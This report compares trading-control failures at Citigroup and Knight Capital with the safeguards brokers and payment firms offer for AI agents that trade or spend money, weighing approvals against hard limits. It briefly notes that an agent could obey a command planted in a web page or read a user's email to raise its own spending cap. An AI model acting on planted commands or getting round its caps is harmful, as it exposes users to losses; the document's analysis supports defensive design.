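According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a client had asked that morning to sell futures on a world share index. The deal exposed Citigroup to European share prices, and the trader wanted to offset part of that exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order management system.

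The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a basket of sell orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries, with a notional value of $444 billion.

The trader checked the size before continuing, but looked at only one field on the screen. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's price at the previous close. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and continued. A minus sign may not look odd on a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

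This kind of error is hard for any approver to catch, because the trader knew what the order should be and what the screen showed appeared to match. An agent's approval prompt could mislead a user in the same way if it repeated the agent's figure or relied on a price feed that had failed. Software that rejected any order it couldn't price would be safer.

### Two confirmations in under 40 seconds

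At 08:56, a window titled "Trade Limit Warning" listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large banks, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through the list.

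Reading the list would have meant scrolling through 40 screenfuls. At three seconds per warning, the time for a quick glance in the 400-order example, it would have taken 36 minutes. The basket had exceeded a $100 million soft limit on its total value, but the most useful warning did not show this. Because of the missing market data, it showed only that the total could not be found. According to the PRA, that warning was at the bottom of the list.

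The next window, titled "Final Trade Confirmation", had none of these faults. It was short and gave the number of remaining orders, 291, and their correct total value, about $196 billion. That was almost 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell. The trader clicked "OK". The orders began to execute at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both windows in at most 40 seconds.

The FCA does not explain why the trader missed the figure, but the trader had just seen a number that seemed to confirm the size, and warnings were routine. In November 2020, another trader in the same business had closed a warning that turned out to matter, and said that traders often saw that warning because of problems with market data and price limits. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* suggests that the system may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, since one click removed them all. The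 experiments on habituation are consistent with this, but most of their participants had little to lose, whereas this trader was a professional trading a bank's money.

Managers also did not check how traders used the override. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody in the region monitored whether overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate.

The trader was still the one who caught the mistake. At 09:07, they opened a different system, which showed the bank's overall exposure, to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. They expected a position of plus $1.075 billion but found minus $800 million, and the figure was growing quickly. After several attempts, they cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30.

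The trader missed a wrong total in a confirmation window but spotted one in a risk report 11 minutes later. The trader had opened the report to check a number, whereas the confirmation was the last step before finishing a task. One incident can't prove that this made the difference, but it suggests that people may catch errors better by comparing an account's actual position with the intended one than by approving each order.

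### What the automatic limits stopped

Automatic controls acted on the basket at three points:

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Orders still live | Value still live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | – | – | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order management system | 58 | $248bn | 291 | $196bn |
| Trader clicks "OK" on the final confirmation | 0 | $0 | 291 | $196bn |
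| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | 7 | $7bn | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspensions while the algorithm was selling | 242 | $163bn | 42 | $24.6bn |

The $1.4 billion that the algorithm sold would account for the gap in the last row. The seven orders that were stopped on entry failed because data was missing or their markets were closed for the holiday, so no size limit stopped them. Limits on how fast the algorithm sent orders appear to have caused most of the suspensions, although those limits weren't designed to catch a basket of the wrong size.

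By the time the trader cancelled the basket, automatic controls had stopped or suspended about 94% of it by value, while the human confirmations had stopped none. The mistake was so large that the $24.6 billion still live was over 400 times the intended sale.

Citigroup avoided a much greater loss partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the whole day. In 14 minutes the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the total it had received. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. If the system had sent the same orders for immediate sale, the trader's discovery at 09:07 would probably have come too late to make much difference.

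### Soft limits in the right place and hard limits in the wrong one

Citigroup had set its soft limits at far more useful levels than its hard ones:

| What the limit measured | Soft block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each order in a basket | $50m | $2bn |
| Total value of the basket | $100m | None in London, $4bn in New York |
| Order size as a share of the stock's average daily volume | 30% | None for orders sent to the algorithm, 95% for orders sent directly to market |

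The $100 million soft limit was less than twice the $58 million that the trader intended to sell. It triggered correctly, but the trader could override it. The trader could not override the $2 billion hard limit, but it was too high to block most of the orders. The intended sale would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the hard limit allowed orders about 12,000 times as large. Citigroup cut the hard limit to $250 million after the incident.

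Even a tighter limit on each order would not have limited the total. With 349 stocks, a basket could reach $87 billion without any order exceeding $250 million. Citigroup needed a hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the incident, but the bank had never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the whole basket. The 95% limit on daily volume would also have cancelled it if that limit had applied to orders sent to the algorithm.

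The $4 billion block was so loose that a trader who meant to sell $58 million could still have sold $3.9 billion, nearly three times what the algorithm actually sold that morning. But the desk sometimes handled trades of about $1 billion, so a hard block at $100 million would have stopped legitimate business. This is a reason to keep both a soft limit near the usual size of a trade and a hard limit at the most the firm could ever want to trade.

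Citigroup added the basket limit for London 11 days after the incident and nine years after adding it for New York. The speed suggests that cost had not kept the bank from adding it earlier.

### When people loosen, disable or ignore controls

Automatic limits depend on the people who set them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. The bank set the limit at 5% in 2015 and raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. Nobody reviewed the setting for the next two years. During the incident, the control suspended only eight orders. The PRA found that a 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

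Other systems at the bank had similar problems. In one that quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum notional value about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without getting approval, which they did not know the bank's policy required.

A limit can also stop working by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup staff asked technicians to switch off a check that another system already performed. A software bug also switched off checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. The fault went undetected until May, when software handling one client's order began generating about 600 orders a second. It generated over a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem before the bank did, because the disabled controls could not raise an alarm.

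Citigroup had tested its controls one system at a time and never followed a test order through all of them. The equivalent of a full test for an agent's user would be to try an oversized purchase through every account and card the agent can use.

Other banks have had similar faults. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Erroneous orders from Merrill Lynch disrupted markets at least 15 times in under two years. The SEC also found that in August 2013, several automatic blocks at Goldman Sachs shut off outgoing options orders because the system was sending too many messages, and an employee lifted the blocks.

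Citigroup also had people whose job was to watch the algorithm's orders, and they did not stop the sale. Within six seconds, the system produced 284 alerts, one for each incoming order over $25 million. The team that normally handled such alerts was on leave, and had handed over to a desk that usually watched clients' orders at 08:48, six minutes before the trader entered the sale. The desk's staff saw the market fall, called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause, but did not escalate the alerts.

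A separate monitoring team received only eight of the 234 alerts about orders suspended for excessive message rates, because its software filtered out the rest. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. Information alerts and approval prompts both depend on someone acting on them, but only a prompt holds the order in the meantime.

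Citigroup described the incident as "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes", as quoted in The Stack's *A Citi popup showed a trader 711 alerts*. The regulators accepted that a typing error was the immediate cause but penalised the bank for its controls. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. The German regulator BaFin also fined a Citigroup subsidiary about €13 million for lacking effective limits, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024).

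### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's 2012 loss to code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

The code was part of Knight's order router, the software that split parent orders into child orders and sent them to markets. The code originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when a parent order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not test whether the old code still worked.

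In late July 2012, Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The software was meant to replace the old code, and it reused the setting that had once switched that code on. A technician copied the new software to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

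At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending emails to staff that named the router and reported an error in the old code. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

When trading began, the eighth server ran the old code. Because it had no working count, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not send this to the router. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. It ended up owning roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

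Knight's unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The positions could therefore grow to more than 3,000 times the limit without it stopping any orders. At the positions' average growth rate, a connected limit would have triggered within about a second.

Knight's other controls were in the wrong place or did not apply. Several systems checked orders before they reached the router, but the router did not compare the orders it sent out with those it had received. A 9.5% price collar did not cover the 212 orders because customers had sent them for the opening auction, before the market opened.

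Knight relied on people to notice when positions grew too large. Senior staff saw the positions building up at the market open, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged during heavy trading. The account holding the positions also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

Technicians then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers began running the old code too, which made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Using a kill function before looking for the cause would have limited the damage, but a kill function also stops legitimate trading, and someone has to be willing to do that.

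The market access rule already required firms to have automatic limits of the kind Knight lacked. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate five months earlier, but it mistakenly stated that the firm had "processes" to comply, when it should have stated that the firm's controls complied. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

### Errors before and after approval

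Citigroup's trader made the mistake before the confirmation windows appeared, so an attentive reader could have caught it there. At Knight, the error arose later, when the router processed 212 legitimate customer orders. A person reviewing those orders would have been right to approve all of them, and the router would still have made 4 million trades. No one could have approved the child orders individually, because the router was making around 1,500 trades a second.

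An AI agent could fail in either way. It might enter an amount of money in a field meant for a number of shares, as the Citigroup trader did, and then ask the user to approve the order. Or the user might approve one $250 purchase, and the agent's software might fail to register that it went through and buy again. If the approval prompt came before the fault, the user would never see the repeat purchases. Checking a running total just before each order is sent would catch them, wherever the fault was.

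Neither firm had a hard block on the total, though each already used a suitable control in another part of its business. Citigroup had the basket limit in New York, and one of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. In both cases the control did not cover the trading that went wrong, which suggests that a user should ask which of an agent's routes to the market a limit leaves out, as well as how strict the limit is.

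Knight could still have used human review to approve changes to its system. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the software installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss. Reviewing eight servers once, while nothing was trading, would have been far easier than judging orders as they arrived, although a second technician could also have missed the server.

Knight had made an earlier mistake in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

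### What investigations leave out

Regulators investigated these incidents because they went badly. The regulators did not report how often Citigroup's traders had seen a warning and clicked "Cancel all", or how many mistaken orders the bank's hard blocks had stopped on other days. Orders that a limit stops and mistakes that a careful trader corrects leave no public record. Case reports therefore cannot show how often warnings or hard blocks catch mistakes.

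Leaks occasionally reveal some of the missing cases, in which a human reviewer caught the mistake. Lake (2025) reports in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that in April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said that its controls would have prevented that anyway. An internal report seen by the *Financial Times* listed 10 near misses of at least $1 billion at Citigroup that year and 13 the year before.

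Adding reviewers does not always prevent errors. In 2020, Citigroup sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it had meant to pay $7.8 million in interest. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes the bank's procedure, in which one person entered the payment, another checked it and a third gave final approval. All three missed the error. Recovering the money involved two years of litigation.

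Investigators also work with hindsight. Some of their conclusions are still secure, such as the conclusion that a working $4 billion cap would have blocked a $444 billion basket. It is less certain that monitoring staff would have stopped the sale sooner if they had escalated the alerts, since that depends on how quickly several people would have understood and acted on them. The regulators were deciding whether firms had broken rules on controls, so they list missing limits in detail but give little information about what the trader was thinking. Both firms settled, and Knight did so without admitting or denying most of the findings.

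Neither firm used an AI agent, and both could trade larger sums than any private investor. An order could empty a private investor's account and still be far below a size limit suitable for a bank.

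## AI agents with access to brokerage and payment accounts

A $4 billion cap is too high to protect someone investing $2,000. The US broker Robinhood protects such a user mainly by restricting the agent to the money in a dedicated, separately funded account. If a user with $50,000 in other accounts deposits $2,000 there, the agent cannot spend the $50,000, however badly it goes wrong.

### Robinhood's first version

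On 27 May 2026, Robinhood launched Agentic Trading and the Agentic Credit Card (Robinhood, 2026). Customers connect an outside agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use other companies' software. The agent can then trade in a dedicated account. At launch it could trade only shares, but Robinhood later added options and crypto.

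InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) pointed out that Robinhood customers did not have to approve each trade. Robinhood said that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", without defining the phrase. Its *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation. At launch, an order therefore seems to have waited for approval only if the agent followed its instructions. An agent that misunderstood them, or obeyed a command planted in a web page, could have placed an order without approval.

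Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes one tool that simulates an order and returns pre-trade warnings, and another that places the order. Robinhood does not say that the agent must use the first tool before the second, or show the warnings to the user. Citigroup's trader at least had the 711 warnings on screen, but here the agent could receive a warning and place the order anyway without telling the user.

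Robinhood notifies the user of every trade. The notification comes too late to stop that trade, but it can help the user stop later ones. Suppose a faulty agent with $2,000 to spend buys $100 of the same share every minute. It will have spent $300 if the user disconnects it right after the third notification, but all $2,000 if the user is in a meeting for the first 20 minutes.

The user can disconnect the agent with one tap, but this may be weaker than a kill function, which also cancels open orders. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees who tested a later agent before its release, says that disabling the agent does not cancel orders it has already submitted. If the public products work the same way, a user who needs to stop the agent's trading quickly has to disconnect it and also cancel its open orders.

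The dedicated account still leaves some risks. The agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including those it can't trade in, so an attacker who hijacks it could steal that information. The employee agreement also allows for a margin account, in which the customer trades with borrowed money and can lose more than they deposited. And the user can raise the cap by adding money. Someone who deposits $2,000, then adds another $2,000 four times to win back losses, has put $10,000 at risk.

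The credit card has firmer controls. The agent gets its own virtual card, with a spending limit that only the user can change, and the user can choose to approve every purchase. One of Robinhood's example instructions is to buy the ingredients for a cake for no more than $50. That $50 is only an instruction, which the agent could misread. The card's limit applies whatever the agent does, but if the user has set it at $500, it won't stop the agent from spending $400 on the ingredients.

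### Approval by default

In September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside its app without connecting an outside agent. By default, the user must approve each trade, but they can turn this setting off. Users can also limit how much the agent trades at a time, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). In November, Robinhood was still rolling out approvals to customers who use outside agents, according to Finder's guide to the accounts.

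The default matters because approvals stay on unless the user turns them off. But users can do that at any time, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with approval prompts off. Robinhood's planned Loops feature will give investors a reason to turn approvals off too, because it is meant to let an agent run a strategy while the user sleeps, and an order that needs approval would have to wait until morning.

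The employee agreement describes automations that can run as often as every minute and place one or more trades each time. The regular US trading day lasts 390 minutes, so an automation that placed one order a minute would produce 390 approval requests a day, nearly as many as in the 400-order example.

Robinhood's published figures do not show whether users review trades. By late September, over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but some tools only do things like look up a price. If one in twenty uses were an order, the average user would have a manageable ten orders a day to review, but if half were, the user would have 100.

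Finder's November guide reports about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, or roughly $8,000 per account. Robinhood has not announced how many users keep approvals on or how many orders they reject, which would allow a comparison with coding agents.

Robinhood also has a commercial reason to make trading easy. The Information reports that most of Robinhood's first-quarter revenue came from customers' trading, largely through payments from the firms and exchanges that receive their orders. Robinhood receives no such payment for a trade that a customer declines to approve. It still turned approvals on by default, so this incentive has not determined every design decision.

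### Limits at Coinbase, approval at Scalable

The crypto exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents in June before users could set a maximum trade size, an option it said would come "soon". In the launch post, Coinbase compared the product to giving the agent a gift card instead of a bank account. Users could give the agent an isolated portfolio, which works like a dedicated account, but they could also connect their main account.

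Coinbase has since added two limits that the user sets, a maximum per order and a maximum for any 24-hour period. It enforces both on its own servers, where neither the agent nor anything typed into the chat can change them. It also checks edited orders against the limits, so an agent can't get around them by placing a $100 order and then raising it to $10,000.

Suppose a user limits an agent to $200 per order and $1,000 per 24 hours. A faulty agent that keeps placing $200 orders has to stop after five, which gives the user time to notice. But it can start again the next day, and after a week it may have spent $7,000. The daily limit slows the loss, and restricting the agent to an isolated portfolio caps the total at that portfolio's balance, so a cautious user would want both. The user also has to know how to revoke the agent's access. Coinbase warns that clearing a chat does not do this.

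Scalable Capital, a German broker, relies more on approval. In August, it opened its platform to assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to Fortune (2026). PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* reports that customers must confirm every trade and savings plan before it executes. They do this in the Scalable Capital app, outside the chat with the assistant. An assistant that has misread its instructions can therefore propose a bad order, but it can't bypass approval by deciding that none is needed.

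A savings plan needs only one confirmation, so a customer who approves investing €200 a month authorises €2,400 a year. Asking once may use the customer's attention better than twelve separate prompts would, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single actions.

Scalable Capital also limits assistants in ways that don't depend on the customer's attention. Customers can restrict an assistant to reading their data, and the company allows deposits and withdrawals only through its own website and app. An attacker who took over the assistant could try to get a bad trade approved but could not use it to withdraw money.

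Interactive Brokers, another US broker, requires slightly more of the customer. The AI drafts trade instructions, and the customer opens a separate tab to review and submit them, according to the broker's *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. The extra step may reduce reflexive approval. ESMA similarly wants soft blocks to take some effort to override. But neither broker has published figures on how many bad orders its customers catch.

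### Payments authorised in advance

An agent that pays for many small services can't wait for the user to approve each payment. Some payment systems therefore use a spending mandate, a permission that the user signs once to cover later payments. Base, a blockchain network developed by Coinbase, calls this a spend permission. According to Base, the first payment records the permission on the blockchain, and later payments need no further registration. Either the user or the app that holds the permission can revoke it.

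A related system for Coinbase wallets limits permission by time. The user chooses which wallets the agent may use and for how long, from 7 to 90 days, with 30 as the default. According to AWS, the agent can sign transactions itself until the permission expires or the user revokes it. An expiry date stops a forgotten agent from spending indefinitely, but the agent could still empty the wallet before that date, so a mandate also needs a limit on the amount.

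The payments company Circle lets users cap how much an agent can transfer, and requires a one-time code sent by email to set or change a spending policy. This keeps the agent from raising its own cap if it can't read the user's email. Many people give agents access to their inbox to handle routine messages, and such an agent might be able to find the code. Circle also warns that its overall cap does not restrict which blockchain programs the agent uses, and recommends adding a list of permitted ones.

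The services differ in who controls the safeguard and in how easily an agent could get around it:

| Service | Safeguard | Who sets it | Can the agent change or avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | Money in the dedicated account | User, by depositing | It can trade only in that account |
| Robinhood, in-app agent | Approval of each trade | On by default; user can turn it off | Robinhood does not say |
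| Robinhood credit card | Spending limit | User | No |
| Coinbase for Agents | Maximum per order and per 24 hours | User | No |
| Scalable Capital | Approval of each order | Scalable | Approval takes place outside the assistant |
| Circle agent wallet | Transfer limit | User, with an emailed code | Only if it can obtain the code |

These descriptions of what the controls are supposed to do come from the companies that sell the services, and none has published a test in which someone tried to make an agent bypass the controls.

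### Whom the broker's checks protect

The automatic checks under the SEC's Market Access Rule also apply to an agent's orders. Robinhood sends customers' orders to trading firms as well as exchanges, so a firm the customer has never dealt with may apply some of these checks.

But the checks mostly protect the broker and the market. In the demonstration that Roberts saw, one instruction was "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Suppose the agent confuses dollars with shares, as Citigroup's trader confused dollars with index units, and orders 200 shares at $12 each, for a total of $2,400. If the account holds $5,000, the order passes a credit check because the customer can pay. It also passes a price collar because the price is normal, and it is far too small to disturb the market.

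A limit would stop this order only if it were based on what the customer wanted, such as a $300 cap the customer had set on each trade. A broker can't easily set such a limit itself, because $2,400 is an ordinary order for many of its customers. An approval prompt could also catch the order, if the customer noticed that the total was $2,400.

It is less clear how brokers' other duties apply. In the US, Regulation Best Interest requires a broker that recommends an investment to act in the customer's best interest. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it likens following an agent's suggestion to following one from the internet or a friend. If Robinhood is right, the duty would not apply to what the agent suggests.

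That argument is more plausible for an agent the customer brings than for one inside Robinhood's app. For the in-app product, Robinhood picks the available models and provides the account, tools and interface. In the employee agreement, it calls the agent a "first-party experience", though it runs on another company's model. Yet Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the page that advertises the in-app agents, carries the disclaimer written for outside agents, in which Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit them.

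### The $250,000 tip

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes the best-known loss, which did not involve a broker. An OpenAI employee built a bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". On 22 February, within three days of going live, the bot tried to send a small crypto tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it had.

The figure of about $250,000 comes from the bot's posts. It was five times what the bot had started with a few days earlier, so most of the loss may have been recent paper gains that the bot might not have been able to cash out. But the mistake would have been the same if the holdings had been worth $50,000.

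Finder mentions no approval gate and no cap on transfers. With a gate, this should have been one of the easier mistakes to catch, because the builder would have expected a small sum and seen a huge one. The prompt would have had to show the value in dollars, since a number of crypto tokens might have meant little to a person in a hurry. Even so, Citigroup's trader clicked "OK" on a prompt that correctly showed a total that was far too large.

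A cap of $1,000 per transfer or a rule about recipients would have blocked the payment even if no one was watching. Coinbase, for example, has a payment wallet that lets agents pay for certain online services but not send money to addresses of their choice. That rule would have prevented the mistake, but also the tip.

Lobstar Wilde's wallet seems to have worked like a dedicated account, since Finder reports no loss beyond what the wallet held. This protected other money but did not reduce the loss within the wallet. If a user funds an agent's account with $2,000, one bad action could therefore lose all of it, unless a smaller limit applies to each order.

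Near misses are even harder to find. In the AllPath case, approval delays cost a trading agent a little money, but only on a practice account.

One crypto transfer and one practice account can't show how often agents lose money or which safeguard works better. The products are also very new. Finder reports that Public, another US broker, began rolling out its agents only on 31 March, two months before Robinhood. Robinhood says its support team can help resolve disputes but has not published how many there have been. A bot that gives away $250,000 in public is bound to attract attention, but customers may have little reason to tell a newspaper about a $300 mistake.

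It is also too early to tell whether agents make their users money. Scalable admits it does not yet know whether its service improves returns, according to The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants*.

### Who bears the loss

Finder reviewed the published terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull in August and found that every platform puts the risk of investment decisions on the customer. At Public, the customer approves each agent before it goes live and is responsible for checking its instructions. At SoFi, the customer sets the trading rules in advance, and the terms treat the customer as making the final decision on every trade.

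The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers US brokerage customers for up to $500,000 if their broker fails and their assets go missing, but it does not cover losses from an agent buying the wrong share through a solvent broker.

Companies could use approval to shift liability to the customer, but under Robinhood's terms, customers already assume all risk for orders their agents place. Robinhood has a separate agreement for employees who were testing unfinished software. It makes the tester responsible for every trade when approvals are off, and also if the approval setting is unavailable or does not work.

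Approval can still change the outcome of a dispute by adding to the evidence. Robinhood says its support team can compare what the user asked for with what the agent did. In the Ford example, the log would show an instruction to spend $200 and an order for $2,400, which is a strong basis for a complaint. If the user had approved the order, the log would show that too, which would weaken the complaint.

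This gives companies a reason to offer approval whether or not users read the prompts. That may not be why they offer it, though, since approval does protect careful users.

### Regulators, lawmakers and professional traders

FINRA addressed brokerage firms' use of agents in its 2026 oversight report, months before Robinhood's launch. It warned that agents may exceed their authority, that their reasoning over many steps can be hard to audit, and that general-purpose agents may not know enough about finance, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The difficulty of auditing affects disputes, because a customer using an outside agent types instructions into another company's chatbot, and Robinhood does not explain how its support team would see them.

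FINRA also identified the risk of herding, in which many agents with similar training make the same trade at once. Neither order limits nor human approval deals with this well. If 50,000 agents each sell $1,000 of one stock, every order may be within its limit and look sensible to the person who approves it, but together the agents sell $50 million. Only someone who sees many customers' orders, such as a broker or exchange, could notice the pattern in time.

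In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about agentic trading. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits and approval procedures. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of a broker's duties, including the duties to supervise and to act in the customer's best interest. They didn't suggest answers or favour approval over limits.

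The lawmakers asked for a reply by 31 July. Finder's November guide mentions the letter and the deadline but no reply, and says the regulatory framework is still being written. Robinhood launched its in-app agents three months after the letter, so the question about outside agents now covers only part of what Robinhood sells.

The UK's FCA said on 24 November that firms using agentic AI keep their regulatory obligations, as do their senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). On this view, a broker that runs its own agent could not hand its duties to the company that built the model. The position of a customer who brings an outside agent is less clear, and the FCA noted that AI can blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity. A firm's responsibility for its systems also does not guarantee compensation, because a broker might meet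 every obligation and correctly execute the agent's mistaken order, leaving the customer with the loss.

St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that professional traders doubt agents will replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The traders have an obvious interest in this conclusion, and relationships matter little to someone buying $200 of Ford stock. Their worry about rogue agents is harder to dismiss, because their firms have risk departments and mandatory limits, while a Robinhood customer may have only a dedicated account and an approval setting that can be turned off with one tap.

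## Which control stops which failure

A cautious customer could want several limits beyond a dedicated account. Suppose the account holds $20,000 and cannot borrow. No order may exceed $1,000, and the agent may trade at most $5,000 a day, counting both purchases and sales. A price collar rejects any order priced more than 3% from the last trade, and the agent may send at most ten orders a minute. The broker enforces these limits on its own servers, so the agent cannot change them. This example is hypothetical, but Coinbase already offers caps per order and per 24 hours.

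### Five failures in one account

Suppose the agent should buy $500 of XYZ but sends an order for $50,000. The order cap blocks it. If the customer had forgotten to set that cap, the daily cap or the account balance would have blocked it. Fewer limits catch smaller mistakes. If the agent has not yet traded that day, only the order cap stops a $5,000 order. A $900 order passes every limit, and the customer ends up with $400 more of XYZ than intended.

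Now suppose the agent sends the right $500 order, but its software fails to register the purchase and keeps buying. At ten orders a minute, the agent spends $5,000 in the first minute, and then the daily cap stops it. Without the cap, it would empty the account in four minutes, leaving the customer little time to notice. With the cap, it can resume each day, but would not spend everything until the fourth day.

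The daily cap has to count all trading, not just the net change in the agent's holdings. Otherwise, an agent stuck in a loop buying and selling the same $500 of shares would never reach it. At ten orders a minute, the agent could make 1,950 round trips in a 390-minute trading day. If each cost 50 cents, it would lose $975.

The same cap also protects a customer much less when the agent makes payments than when it buys shares. If the agent mistakenly buys $5,000 of shares and selling them costs 1%, undoing the mistake costs $50. If it instead sends ten $500 payments to a stranger, the customer might lose the full $5,000.

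A $500 order for the wrong company passes every limit, because its size is right and the price collar compares its price with that company's own last trade. A list of permitted shares would block the order, unless the wrong company was on the list. The customer can sell the shares, so if they fall 10% before anyone notices, the loss is about $50.

An agent can also lose money without making any obvious mistake. Suppose it buys $2,500 of shares every morning, sells them every afternoon and loses an average of 2%, or $50 a day. It breaks no limit and could continue for more than a year. A loss limit of $1,000 would stop it after 20 trading days. A customer who checked the balance every week could stop it sooner, after losing $250. Approving each order would help less, because a losing strategy's orders can look like a profitable one's. A loss limit can also stop a good strategy after bad luck,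 so a person has to decide whether the agent should start again.

Finally, many customers' agents might read the same alarming headline and sell, while every account stays within its limits. FINRA warned about this herding.

| Control | $500 order sent as $50,000 | Repeating $500 order | Wrong company | Losing strategy | Many agents selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 account, no borrowing | Blocks it | Stops it at $20,000 | No effect | Caps the loss at $20,000 | No effect |
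| $1,000 order cap | Blocks it | No effect | No effect | No effect | Splits large sales |
| $5,000 daily cap | Blocks it | Stops it at $5,000 | No effect | Limits the daily loss | Slows large sales |
| 3% price collar | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Ten orders a minute | No effect | Slows it | No effect | No effect | Slows large sales slightly |
| *Added:* list of permitted shares | No effect | No effect | Blocks it if the company is not listed | No effect | No effect |
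| *Added:* $1,000 loss limit | No effect | Little effect | Little effect | Stops it | Helps once agents have lost money |
| *Added:* automated reviewer | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it if the customer named the company | Unlikely to catch it | Unlikely to catch it |
| *Added:* human approval of each order | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it | Unlikely to catch it | May delay it |
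| *Added:* pause across many accounts | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can stop it |

The entries for the automated reviewer and human approval are judgements, because there appear to be no published tests of either on an agent's trades. The price collar stops none of these failures because it guards against badly priced orders.

### Agents acting on the same signal

Bank of England officials have warned about agents selling together. In June, Breeden said that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, raised a similar concern in November (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

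The evidence on whether agents copy each other is mixed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes work by Hansen and Lee, who repeated a classic herding experiment using language models in place of finance professionals. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But when Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in situations where that was profitable.

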